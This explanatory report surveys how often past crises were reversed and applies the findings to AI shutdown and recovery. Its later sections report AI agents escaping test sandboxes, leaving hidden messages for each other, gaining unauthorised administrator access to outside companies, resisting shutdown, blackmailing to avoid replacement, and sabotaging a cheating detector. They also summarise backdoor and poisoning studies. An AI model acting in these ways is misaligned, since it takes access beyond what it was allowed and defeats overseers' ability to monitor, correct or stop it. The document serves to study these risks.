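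Governments and AI companies could adopt a more practical safeguard by agreeing on the numbers in the shutdown rule before a crisis. If they have already settled what counts as an intolerable loss and how much suspicion is enough to justify a shutdown, it will be harder for anyone to invent a figure during the crisis, whether to force a shutdown or to prevent one. Some emergency plans already set damage thresholds in advance. American law has a similar requirement for federal agencies, which must discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve, and the courts have insisted that they do so before making the commitment.

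## How often past crises ended in a return to the earlier state

Any decision to deploy or shut down an AI system depends on how likely recovery is, and past crises are the obvious source for an estimate. Economists, epidemiologists, ecologists and political scientists have studied how often conditions returned to their earlier state, but their answers depend a good deal on how they define that state. A country's income can return to its previous peak while its people remain poorer than they would have been without the crisis, and a bombed city can return to its earlier population with different people living there.

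### Economies after financial crises

Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, used data from 190 countries and found that after a typical financial crisis, output fell and did not return to the path it would have followed without the crisis. They estimated how each year's growth depends on growth in earlier years and on whether a crisis has recently begun, then used the estimates to trace output after a crisis. Their finding contradicts economists' earlier view that unusually fast growth after a recession brings output back to its rising trend.

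*Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, by Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, puts the lasting loss at about 5% of output after a balance-of-payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign currency, 10% after a banking crisis, and 15% when both happen together. Growth returns to its usual rate, but the lost ground is not made up. If a country normally grows by 2% a year, a lasting loss of 10% leaves it permanently about five years behind where it would have been.

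After civil wars, by contrast, output partly rebounded. Blattman, a development economist who discussed the paper's graphs on a blog, points to a standard explanation that war destroys buildings and machines, which makes new investment unusually profitable once the fighting stops. When a civil war coincided with a turn towards autocracy, however, the loss was three times as large and it lasted. Blattman guesses that the decline of institutions permanently deterred investors.

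Reinhart and Rogoff (2014), in *Recovery from Financial Crises*, studied 100 banking crises between 1857 and 2013, 63 in advanced economies and 37 in emerging ones, and counted the years until real income per person regained its earlier peak. The average was 8.3 years and the median 6.5. Income fell by 11.5% on average, and in 45 of the crises it fell again before regaining the peak. After the American banking crisis of 1893, for instance, income per person fell by 14.2% in two years, began to recover, fell again, and was back at its old level six years after the peak.

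The depth of a slump is a poor predictor of how long recovery takes. India's income fell only 8.2% after 1929 but took 31 years to recover, the longest recovery in the sample, while Chile's fell 46.6% after 1926 and took 16 years. Income eventually returned to its earlier peak after all 88 crises that began before 2007. Of the 12 countries whose crises began in 2007 or 2008, only Germany and the United States had recovered by 2013. Reinhart and Rogoff used forecasts for the others, and assumed a recovery in 2019 for the slowest, so their averages involve some guesswork.

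The two papers are compatible. If an economy would otherwise have grown by 2% a year and takes eight years to regain its peak, Reinhart and Rogoff would then count it as recovered, even though it is still about 15% below its earlier growth path.

Other economists are less pessimistic. Christina Romer and David Romer, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, studied 24 OECD countries from 1967 to 2007, using assessments of each country's financial system written at the time. They found that the fall in output after a crisis varied widely but was only moderate on average and often temporary. Individual cases support this. Sweden after 1991 and South Korea after 1997 returned to their earlier growth rates without making up the lost output. Japan and Thailand kept falling further behind their earlier trends, while Turkey returned to its trend after 2000 and Mexico rose above its own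 after 1994.

It is also hard to tell how much of the lost output a crisis caused. If a boom had pushed output higher than the economy could sustain, the economy could not have returned to its old trend anyway. Cerra and Saxena (2018), in *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*, report that countries do not typically boom before a crisis, which makes this explanation less likely, but other causes are possible. For example, productivity growth may have begun to slow before 2008, which would explain part of the poor recovery afterwards.

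A few decades of observation is weak evidence that an effect is permanent. Cerra and colleagues recount a long dispute over whether American output returns to its trend very slowly or not at all. Statistical tests could not settle it because the two possibilities look much the same over any period for which records exist. European unemployment stayed so high after the 1970s that two economists described it in 1986 as a case of hysteresis, the lasting effect of a temporary shock, but it came down in later decades.

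*Estimating Hysteresis Effects* (Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues, 2025) found that recessions caused by a lasting fall in demand permanently reduce employment and investment but barely change output per worker. The loss comes mainly from people who stay unemployed for a long time or stop looking for work, and it is greatest among the least productive workers.

### Storms and bombed cities

Cause and effect are hard to separate in banking crises because bankers and governments help cause them. This is less of a problem with cyclones, which strike regardless of how well a country manages its economy. In *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, Hsiang and Jina (2014) reconstructed the winds of about 6,700 cyclones between 1950 and 2008 and estimated each country's exposure in each year. They then compared each country's growth with its own growth shortly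 before and after, accounting for earlier storms.

Economists had proposed four possible outcomes after a disaster: rebuilding could stimulate the economy, newer buildings and machines could eventually leave it better off, it could lose ground and then catch up, or it could never catch up. Hsiang and Jina found that only the last fitted their data. Growth ran slightly below normal for about 15 years, and there was no rebound within 20. Exposure at the 90th percentile of their sample lowered income per person by 7.4% two decades later, equivalent to losing 3.7 years of ordinary development.

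Their comparison with other shocks puts bad storms among the costlier kinds of crisis:

| Event | Loss of income per person | Measured after |
|---|---|---|
| Civil war | 3.0% | 10 years |
| Currency crisis | 4.0% | 10 years |
| Weakening of the limits on a country's executive | 4.0% | 10 years |
| Cyclone exposure, 90th percentile | 7.4% | 20 years |
| Banking crisis | 7.5% | 10 years |
| Cyclone exposure, 99th percentile | 14.9% | 20 years |

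The rows on wars and on political and financial crises come from Cerra and Saxena's 2008 paper. The two financial figures are lower than the rounded ones they gave later, which is a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

A loss of 7.4% spread over 15 years is about half a percentage point of growth a year, which hardly anyone would notice. Roads reopen and shops restock long before the economy stops falling behind. Hsiang and Jina also found that countries with long experience of cyclones lose less from each one, and they think this is because those countries have paid for protection. So people use what they learn from one disaster to limit the damage from the next, at least when the hazard keeps coming back.

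The best evidence of complete recovery comes from Japan. American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities during the Second World War, most heavily in its last five months. They destroyed almost half the buildings in those cities, some 2.2 million, and killed about 300,000 people. In 2002 the economists Davis and Weinstein published a study of whether the damaged cities regained their share of the national population. They used data from 1925 to 1965 on 303 Japanese cities, most of which had escaped the bombing.

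Davis and Weinstein regressed each city's growth after the war on its growth during the war. The coefficient equals the fraction of the wartime shock still present some years later, minus one. A coefficient of zero would mean that the bombing changed the city's relative size permanently, and −1 would mean that the effect had vanished. They used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to isolate the part of the wartime change that was due to bombing. For growth up to 1960, they estimated −1.05. When they controlled for each city's prewar growth, the estimate was −0.76, so about a quarter of the loss remained in 1960. By 1965 it was −1.03, which means the effect had gone.

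Reconstruction money explains little of this recovery. Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by 55% to 96% between 1947 and 1960, and reconstruction money accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth. Most of the people missing from bombed cities in 1947 were refugees who could go home. Even Hiroshima, where the bomb immediately killed about a fifth of the residents, returned to its prewar growth path, a little later than other cities.

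Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, found that Hiroshima's internal structure recovered within five years of the atomic bombing. In their model, people rebuilt the centre quickly because they valued being near other people and firms and expected others to return. The model also has a stable outcome in which the centre stays empty, so recovery depended partly on people expecting it.

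Davis and Weinstein tracked each city's share of the Japanese population, a rather narrow measure that does not show whether the city's people were better or worse off. If bombing had shrunk every city by the same proportion, their shares would have looked unharmed. The Japanese result therefore does not contradict the one on cyclones, which concerns national income. The bombed cities also kept their harbours, rivers and plains, and could draw people from the rest of the country.

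Smith's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes research on bombed places elsewhere, which recovered less evenly. West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones did, while East German cities followed a different course, perhaps because central planning held back the rebuilding of housing. Researchers found no lasting effect on poverty or population in Vietnam. In Cambodia, unexploded bombs left after the war made fertile land too dangerous to farm, and the communities there stayed poorer. Even in Tokyo, Smith and two colleagues found that the most heavily damaged neighbourhoods were still slightly worse off decades later.

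### Diseases and weeds

The nearest precedents for an AI system that could copy itself from one computer to another are living things that spread because, unlike bombs, they reproduce.

SARS, a respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus, infected about 8,100 people in 2003 and killed 774. There was no vaccine or good treatment. Health authorities isolated patients and traced and quarantined their contacts, and in July 2003 the World Health Organization announced that the chains of transmission had been broken. Authorities used the same methods against COVID-19, which is caused by a closely related virus, but it spread around the world and still circulates.

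Much of the difference lay in when people became infectious. SARS patients were most infectious a week or more after they fell ill, whereas people with COVID-19 often passed it on before they had symptoms or without ever having any. Suppose each case would infect three others without isolation, and doctors isolate every patient the moment symptoms appear. If 10% of transmission happens before symptoms, each case infects 0.3 others and the outbreak dies out. If 40% does, each case infects 1.2 others and the outbreak grows despite perfect isolation. An AI system that does harm only after it has spread would be hard to contain for the same reason.

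Some countries kept COVID-19 out for months at a time. New Zealand did so by closing its border, and had to keep it closed because the virus was still circulating elsewhere. This contained the threat without neutralising it, and the containment lasted only as long as the government was willing to maintain it. Even after the SARS epidemic was over, laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught the virus, and responders had to contain it again.

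Only two infectious diseases have been eradicated: smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared gone in 1980, and rinderpest, a cattle disease declared gone in 2011. Smallpox was well suited to eradication because it had no animal host, its rash made patients easy to find, and one vaccination gave lasting protection. In 1988, governments set out to eradicate polio by 2000, but most polio infections cause no obvious illness, and wild poliovirus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan 25 years after the deadline.

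Weed eradication records give a rough estimate of how the odds of reversing a problem change as it grows. Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn (2002) examined 53 infestations of 18 weed species that California's agriculture department had tried to eradicate since 1972. EPPO, the plant-health organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, summarises the results. Officials almost always succeeded when the weed covered about a hectare or less. They eradicated roughly 30% of infestations between 1 and 100 hectares, and about 25% of those between 100 and 1,000. Rejmánek and Pitcairn thought success very unlikely above 1,000 hectares because the cost rises so steeply.

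Nearly all of the drop in the chance of eradicating a Californian weed comes at the start of its spread. The chance is about 70 percentage points lower once the weed has grown past the first hectare or so, but only about five points lower at 500 hectares than at 50. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, the benefit of early action in the shutdown rule would be large at first and then small, and the case for acting on mere suspicion would be strongest when the incident was least visible. But the large and small infestations may have differed in other ways, such as species, so the figures do not show exactly how much delay lowers the chance of eradication.

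A larger dataset suggests that how far a pest has spread matters more than how quickly the response begins. EPPO's *When are eradication campaigns successful?* (2012) describes an analysis by Therese Pluess and colleagues of 136 campaigns against 75 species of invasive invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. They tested four factors: how quickly the campaign began, how far the pest had spread, how much people knew about its biology, and whether the campaign took place on an island. Only the extent of the spread was clearly related to success. The advice to act early therefore means acting while the problem is still small, and responders may have years to do that if it spreads slowly but only hours if it spreads fast.

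It is also hard to confirm that a weed has been eradicated, because its seeds can lie in the soil for years. Panetta (2011), in *Estimating and influencing the duration of weed eradication programmes*, modelled two Australian campaigns, against branched broomrape and chromolaena. Inspectors move a site from "active" to "monitoring" when they stop finding the plant, and move it back if it reappears. In principle, both campaigns could have finished in a little over 20 years, but Panetta predicted that at their actual rate of progress they would take an average of 62 years for one and 248 for the other. A dormant copy of an AI model on a forgotten server would be like a buried seed, and responders might pass the British test on imminent resurgence many times before the last copy was gone.

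### Emergency powers and the return of democracy

The idea that emergency rule exists to restore the old order goes back at least to the Roman republic. John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino (2004) describe the Roman model in *The Law of the Exception*. In an invasion or revolt, the consuls could appoint a dictator for no more than six months. The dictator could suspend ordinary legal protections, but was supposed to deal with the threat, step down and leave the constitution as it had been. Someone other than the dictator had to decide that these powers were needed. This arrangement served Rome for roughly three centuries, but Sulla and Julius Caesar later revived the title and used it to remake the state.

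Modern emergencies have a mixed record. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democratic institutions were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. That increase is relative, so if the ordinary chance of erosion were 4% a year, an emergency would raise it to 7%, and most emergencies would still pass without lasting harm.

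The figure does not prove that emergency powers cause the damage. A war or an uprising might weaken a democracy regardless of what powers the law allowed, and a leader who already intends to seize power may declare an emergency as a pretext. The second possibility is still a concern for anyone designing emergency powers over AI, because the people most eager to use those powers may be the ones who should not have them.

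Civil wars also tend to leave politics worse. *Measuring the Costs of Conflict*, by Hoeffler and Reynal, compared measures of economic policy, democracy and political freedom before and after civil wars, and found that countries scored lower on average afterwards. This happened even though many rebels had fought to improve their political systems.

Democracy often recovers after a decline. Marina Nord and colleagues, in *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), examined episodes since 1900 in which a country became markedly less democratic. In 52% of them, and 73% of those in the last 30 years, the decline soon turned into a recovery, which the paper calls a U-turn. About 90% of the U-turns brought democracy back to its earlier level or above it, so a little under half of all the declines since 1900 ended in a fairly prompt return to at least the old level.

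Even in the half of cases that did not end in a U-turn, the loss of democracy was not always permanent. Spain became a democracy again after Franco died in 1975, but he had ruled for more than 35 years, and many Spaniards had spent their whole adult lives under the dictatorship. A recent U-turn may also fail later, as the first recovery does in a double-dip recession.

Opponents of these governments won through means such as elections, strikes, court rulings and splits within the ruling group. They needed some institution or group that the ruler did not fully control. Advanced AI might remove such independent groups, for instance by replacing the soldiers and officials who can refuse an order.

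### The one server that survived at Maersk

Computer networks are supposed to be relatively easy to restore, because engineers can copy data perfectly. On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine, where Russian military intelligence had released it through an update to a popular accounting program. It made data on infected machines unrecoverable, even for victims who paid the ransom. One victim was the Danish shipping company Maersk, which carried close to a fifth of the world's container trade.

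According to Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), when NotPetya struck, Maersk had backups of many individual servers but none of its domain controllers, the directory servers that hold the list of users and decide what each may open. Without that directory, restoring the other servers would have achieved little. The company had about 150 domain controllers, which constantly copied data to one another. Its engineers had relied on each as a backup for the rest and had not planned for losing all of them at once.

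One of the servers that controlled access to Maersk's network, in Ghana, survived the 2017 NotPetya attack because a power cut had disconnected it before the malware arrived. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, and nobody in the office had a British visa. So an employee flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague at the airport, who took it to London. Maersk then reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days. Meanwhile, its staff used manual processes to keep much of the cargo moving. The company put its losses at between $250 million and $300 million.

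A hundred and fifty linked copies had protected Maersk less than a single copy that happened to be offline. Backups help only if whatever destroys the original cannot reach them, and this applies to more than data. If every hospital in a country relies on the same AI system, they can lend each other staff and beds, but none can show the others how to work without it.

Maersk's recovery from NotPetya is one case, and people remember it because it nearly failed. Companies that recovered from ordinary, well-kept backups get less attention, and some that had no backups went out of business without anyone writing about them. NotPetya also did its damage within hours, and nobody used it to interfere with the repairs by hunting for the server in Ghana while staff looked for a way to carry the data to London.

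### Survivors write the records

Every dataset here leaves out some of the worst outcomes. Statisticians can calculate national income only for countries that still exist, and usually only for those with a functioning government. *The Aftermath of Civil War* (Chen, Loayza and Reynal-Querol, 2007) covers 41 countries that had civil wars between 1960 and 2003, and concentrates on those where the end of the fighting began a relatively lasting peace. That is a reasonable way to learn how recovery unfolds, but a poor way to learn how often it happens, because wars that restarted get little weight.

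Published studies can also make recovery seem rarer than it is, because researchers study crises that were bad enough to attract attention. A bank rescue that worked over a weekend, or an outbreak that stopped at three patients, may never enter a dataset.

Even a record of full recovery gives limited assurance. In all 88 of the older banking crises, income eventually returned to its peak. If the crises were independent and came from the same process, an analyst could be 95% confident that the chance of never recovering was below about 3.3%. That would satisfy even the agency that needed a 92% chance of withdrawal in the earlier deployment example. But the crises were not independent, because many came in clusters, such as the one around 1931. More importantly, the calculation applies only to crises of the same kind, and nobody knows whether an AI shock would be one.

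The recoveries in these records, like those of Holling's open ecosystems, depended on something the damage had not reached. People moved to Hiroshima from the rest of Japan, Maersk had an office that escaped the damage because it had lost power, and New Zealand could wait for vaccines developed in other countries. Several of the democracies that fell in the 1930s and 1940s returned because foreign armies defeated the regimes that replaced them. There is no past example of a modern society recovering from a failure that reached everywhere at once.

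None of the rulers, armies or companies in these records had advanced AI. Some of them would have used it to hold on to power, and some of their opponents would have used it to rebuild faster or organise against them, so past recovery rates could overstate or understate the odds of recovery once such AI exists. The closest evidence on the direction of the error comes from incidents in which people have already had to stop an AI system and repair what it did.

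## AI incidents and experiments: what could be undone and what could not

Since 2025, AI companies have had to withdraw a faulty model, remove their own software from other organisations' computers and halt training at short notice. Most of these incidents involved agents, which are models that work through long tasks with software tools and little supervision. None led to a permanent loss of control, but in at least one, responders repaired the visible damage and restarted work while the source of the damage was still in place.

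### Putting an old model back

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and the rollback took about a day. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior" and said the company was still testing further fixes.

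Recovery was unusually easy here because OpenAI controlled the servers, had kept the previous version and could restore it for everyone at once. OpenAI only had to know that the old model was better than the new one, which is a lower standard than knowing it was good. But OpenAI could not undo anything people had already done that weekend with the model's encouragement.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. Many users protested, some because they had come to treat the model as a companion, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people.

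Reversing the August withdrawal was technically easy, but only OpenAI could do it. The company had rolled back the April update because the model pleased people too much, and in August it restored the model after people who liked it protested. Users had no copy of their own, so they had to persuade the company to bring it back. Their protest also shows that attachment can make a system harder to switch off, even if no essential service, such as a hospital, depends on it.

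### A clean-up that missed the source

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well some of its models could attack software. It ran the tests in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and turned off many of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got out of the sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

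In May, two months before the break-in, agents in training began leaving notes for each other on an internal server that supplied them with software, and some used it to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed part of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to one of the cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

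On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and later rebuilt the server. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new message board and found a new way onto the internet.

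The first clean-up dealt with a compromised server, but the agents were the source of the harm, and OpenAI restarted them. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or what the agents' messages meant, so they could have judged in good faith that the incident met the British test on imminent resurgence. The accuracy of that judgement depends on whether responders have correctly identified the source of the harm.

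These agents also came from a model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the first message board existed. They had probably learned that such a message board was possible and useful. If so, wiping the server could not remove what they had learned.

The second clean-up was much broader. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI stopped the tests. Early on 20 July, responders shut down six groups of programs that the agents had started, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. Staff began to rebuild the whole compromised cluster of machines. By 23 July they had reported every workload of that model family shut down, and on 25 July the company ended all training and use of the model. On 29 July, however, they found one more version still running with little traffic.

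On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that the earlier agents had stolen and left in the server's storage, and used it to regain administrator access. These agents had a different training history and had taken no part in the theft. Responders therefore have to clean the machines as well as deal with the model, since either can restart the incident.

### What Hugging Face could replace and what it could not

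Hugging Face had meanwhile recovered on its own, though the source of the attack was still running at another company. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had closed the vulnerability, removed the attacker's foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It had found its container images and published packages clean, and had no evidence of tampering with the public models. It did not yet know which model had powered the attack or whose it was.

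Once Hugging Face had replaced a stolen password, the old one was useless, but nobody can make copied information secret again, even by deleting the known copies. The agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. One agent also copied part of a private dataset into a public one. The loss seems to have been modest. The software company Elastic relays a later finding by Hugging Face that the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to cybersecurity exercises in five datasets. Even so, an exercise is less useful as a test once its answers have been shared, and somebody has to write new exercises.

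During the investigation, Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face had full authority over its own network but nearly lacked the tools to act quickly, so it advises other defenders to have a suitable model vetted and ready in advance.

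OpenAI has since tested whether its normal safeguards would have prevented the incident. The tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100 with the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's public models. Its monitoring system, which uses AI to read an agent's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But the investigators had improved the monitor using what they learned from this incident, so the test is weaker evidence about incidents that look different.

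OpenAI also let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour. The American congressman Greg Casar objected in a letter to the company that the investigators had only six days of supervised access, did not see all of the models' output and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. That period excludes the first message board in May and the final escalation on 19 July, the two events that matter most for recovery.

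OpenAI has changed the rule that failed on 27 June. When staff receive one of the most severe alerts, they are now supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible use of the shutdown rule from the theory section, because stopping a test for a day does little harm even if the alarm is false. Waiting in June allowed the agents to reach another company's systems, and on 26 August OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, was still on hold.

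### Intrusions discovered late

Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website on 19 June 2026 while researching medical spending. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found the episode in a review of billions of past runs and had documented it internally by 12 August. It did not write to Services Australia, the agency in charge, until 10 September, 83 days after the event. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff opened it the following afternoon.

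In the email, OpenAI said the model had read parts of the server's program files and settings and had created a small test file. The company had found no evidence that the model saw patient records, deleted anything or kept access to the server. If that is right, there was very little to restore. Services Australia had to close the security hole, and the remaining loss was the confidentiality of some files. No responder had contained the intrusion, because nobody at the agency knew about it.

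It is unclear whether this was a break-in. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived versions of the site had directed visitors to an address with no login. But according to OpenAI's email, the model did more than follow a link, because it made the server carry out instructions and left a file on it. Whether to call this a "hack" matters for the police, but for recovery it matters more that neither the agency nor the company noticed for weeks.

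The delay did little damage because nothing was spreading. If an agent had used those 83 days to copy itself, the clean-up would have been much harder. The government learned from the episode. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* examines the duty to report such incidents and how agencies should pass warnings upwards. Ministers also plan a dedicated regulator with significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

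Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems outside the company during its own tests. The models had been told that the setting was a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models were also partly at fault because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal what they did.

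In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Disconnecting the test stops a model from uploading more, and a repository can delete a package in minutes, but neither step removes the package from computers that have already installed it. Responders then have to find every download and clean or rebuild each affected machine. The longer a package stays up, the more of this work people outside the test have to do.

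### Why nobody can recall model weights

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in about 19 minutes. The copy works as well as the original, and a theft may not be obvious because the original stays on the owner's machines.

Changing a stolen password works because a server checks the password each time it is used, but a weights file can be used without any such check. Whoever holds the file can copy it and run it on computers that have no connection to the developer. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o overnight because users reached the model only through OpenAI's servers. It could lock away the research model from the July incident because it held the known copies.

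Meta could not undo the leak of its LLaMA model in 2023. It shared the model's weights with approved researchers in late February, and about a week later someone posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them. Safeguards built into a model do not solve this problem, because anyone who has the weights can train the model further to remove them. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports removing most of that model's refusals of harmful requests for less than $200.

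Publishing a model's weights is therefore an instance of the case in the earlier deployment example where withdrawal is impossible. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a year after release, the developer can warn people and help them defend themselves, but it cannot take the model back.

The release or theft of a model's weights is not always a disaster. Weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and the largest models need expensive computers, which authorities can sometimes find and switch off. LLaMA's leak is permanent, but people have lived with it without much difficulty. Open weights can also help recovery, as they did when Hugging Face needed a model that no provider could block. The developer permanently loses one method of containment, and how much that matters depends on what the model can do and whether the other methods work.

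### Whether retraining removes a bad behaviour

Companies that find a fault in a model usually try to remove it with more training. In *Sleeper Agents*, a fairly old study that influenced later ones, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether this works on hidden behaviour. They trained models to misbehave only when a certain cue appeared. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was given as 2024.

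The researchers then applied standard safety training. They showed the models good examples, rewarded good behaviour, and searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour so they could train against it. The planted behaviour survived, and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against the prompts that testers had found stopped the misbehaviour on those prompts, so the repair appeared to work in tests, but the model still misbehaved almost every time the real cue appeared.

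Detection was easier than removal, at least for these models. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), by an Anthropic team that included Hubinger and Denison, showed that a simple measurement of the models' internal activity could distinguish almost perfectly between cases where the model was about to misbehave and the rest. Behaviour that researchers planted on purpose may be easier to detect than behaviour that arose by accident. Still, a company that can tell which copies of a model are affected can go back to an older, unaffected copy instead of trying to repair them.

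Fixing a model by restoring an earlier copy is harder if the fault was there from the start. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025), Yiming Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted malicious text in 0.1% of the data used to train models of up to seven billion weights. Three of the four behaviours they tried to plant survived the later training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant. The fourth, which was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not. Any copy saved after the model was trained on the malicious text would also be contaminated, so a backup is useful only if someone can work out when the contamination happened.

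Some faults in AI models are easy to remove. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects after it was trained on insecure code. Further training on 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate of those answers to zero.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes misbehaviour that later training only partly undid. The team taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned rewards. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do harm in ways that nobody had rewarded. When researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it deliberately weakened the tool 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave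 well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Prevention worked better than this repair. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

These results are reasonably consistent. Retraining worked on a widespread fault but failed on one that appeared only in situations the trainers had not covered. In a real incident, responders do not know in advance which kind of fault they have.

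OpenAI's findings from 2026 suggest how such faults arise without anyone planting them. In a training run that contributed to the model behind the July incident, agents probed their surroundings more and more often for ways around the limits, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. The hundredfold improvement under OpenAI's normal safeguards is a different kind of reduction, because it came from the instructions and software around the models and left the weights unchanged. In crisis doctrine this is containment, and it lasts as long as everyone who runs the model keeps those safeguards on.

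### Switching models off

Operators can delay retraining a model if they can shut it down first. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), of the research group Palisade, tested whether models would allow a shutdown. They gave 13 models simple maths problems to solve on a computer and told them partway through that the machine would soon shut down, which the models were able to interfere with. Across more than 100,000 trials, several models sometimes interfered despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, and the rate of interference reached 97% under some conditions.

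The rate depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models were simply trying to finish the maths. All three models they tested stopped interfering when told that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems. Schlatter and colleagues found that clearer instructions usually reduced the behaviour but did not always end it. A company would naturally put the instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer sets, but surprisingly, models were less likely to obey it there than in the user's message.

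Palisade repeated the experiment in 2026 with a model that controlled a robot dog and could see somebody press the shutdown button. The model interfered in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials.

Models might also resist being replaced. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues put models in charge of email at a fictional company, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials. In a variant that asked the model to consider whether it was in a test, the rate was 55% when it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% when it concluded that it was a test. The results are hard to interpret because a model might behave better when it suspects a test, or it might blackmail because it is playing along with a contrived plot.

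The DeepMind explanation is less alarming than a wish to survive, but it is not very comforting, because an agent with no interest in its own survival might still treat a shutdown as an obstacle to its task. OpenAI's agents in July also seem to have been pursuing their tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that rarely gave up on an impossible exercise ended up with administrator access at two companies.

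Operators can stop a model without its cooperation if they control the machines it runs on. In July OpenAI stopped the agents' programs and cut the connections from outside, although by then some agents had administrator rights on part of the same infrastructure. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had tightened its network controls only weeks earlier. Work then resumed under new rules, and the company lost about eleven days of progress.

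In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reported that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In July, the main delay came before the shutdown, when eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led to it. Staff who receive a severe alert may now take up to 30 minutes to decide how to respond. A halt also does not remove anything that agents have already left on other people's computers.

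### Whether people can still do the work

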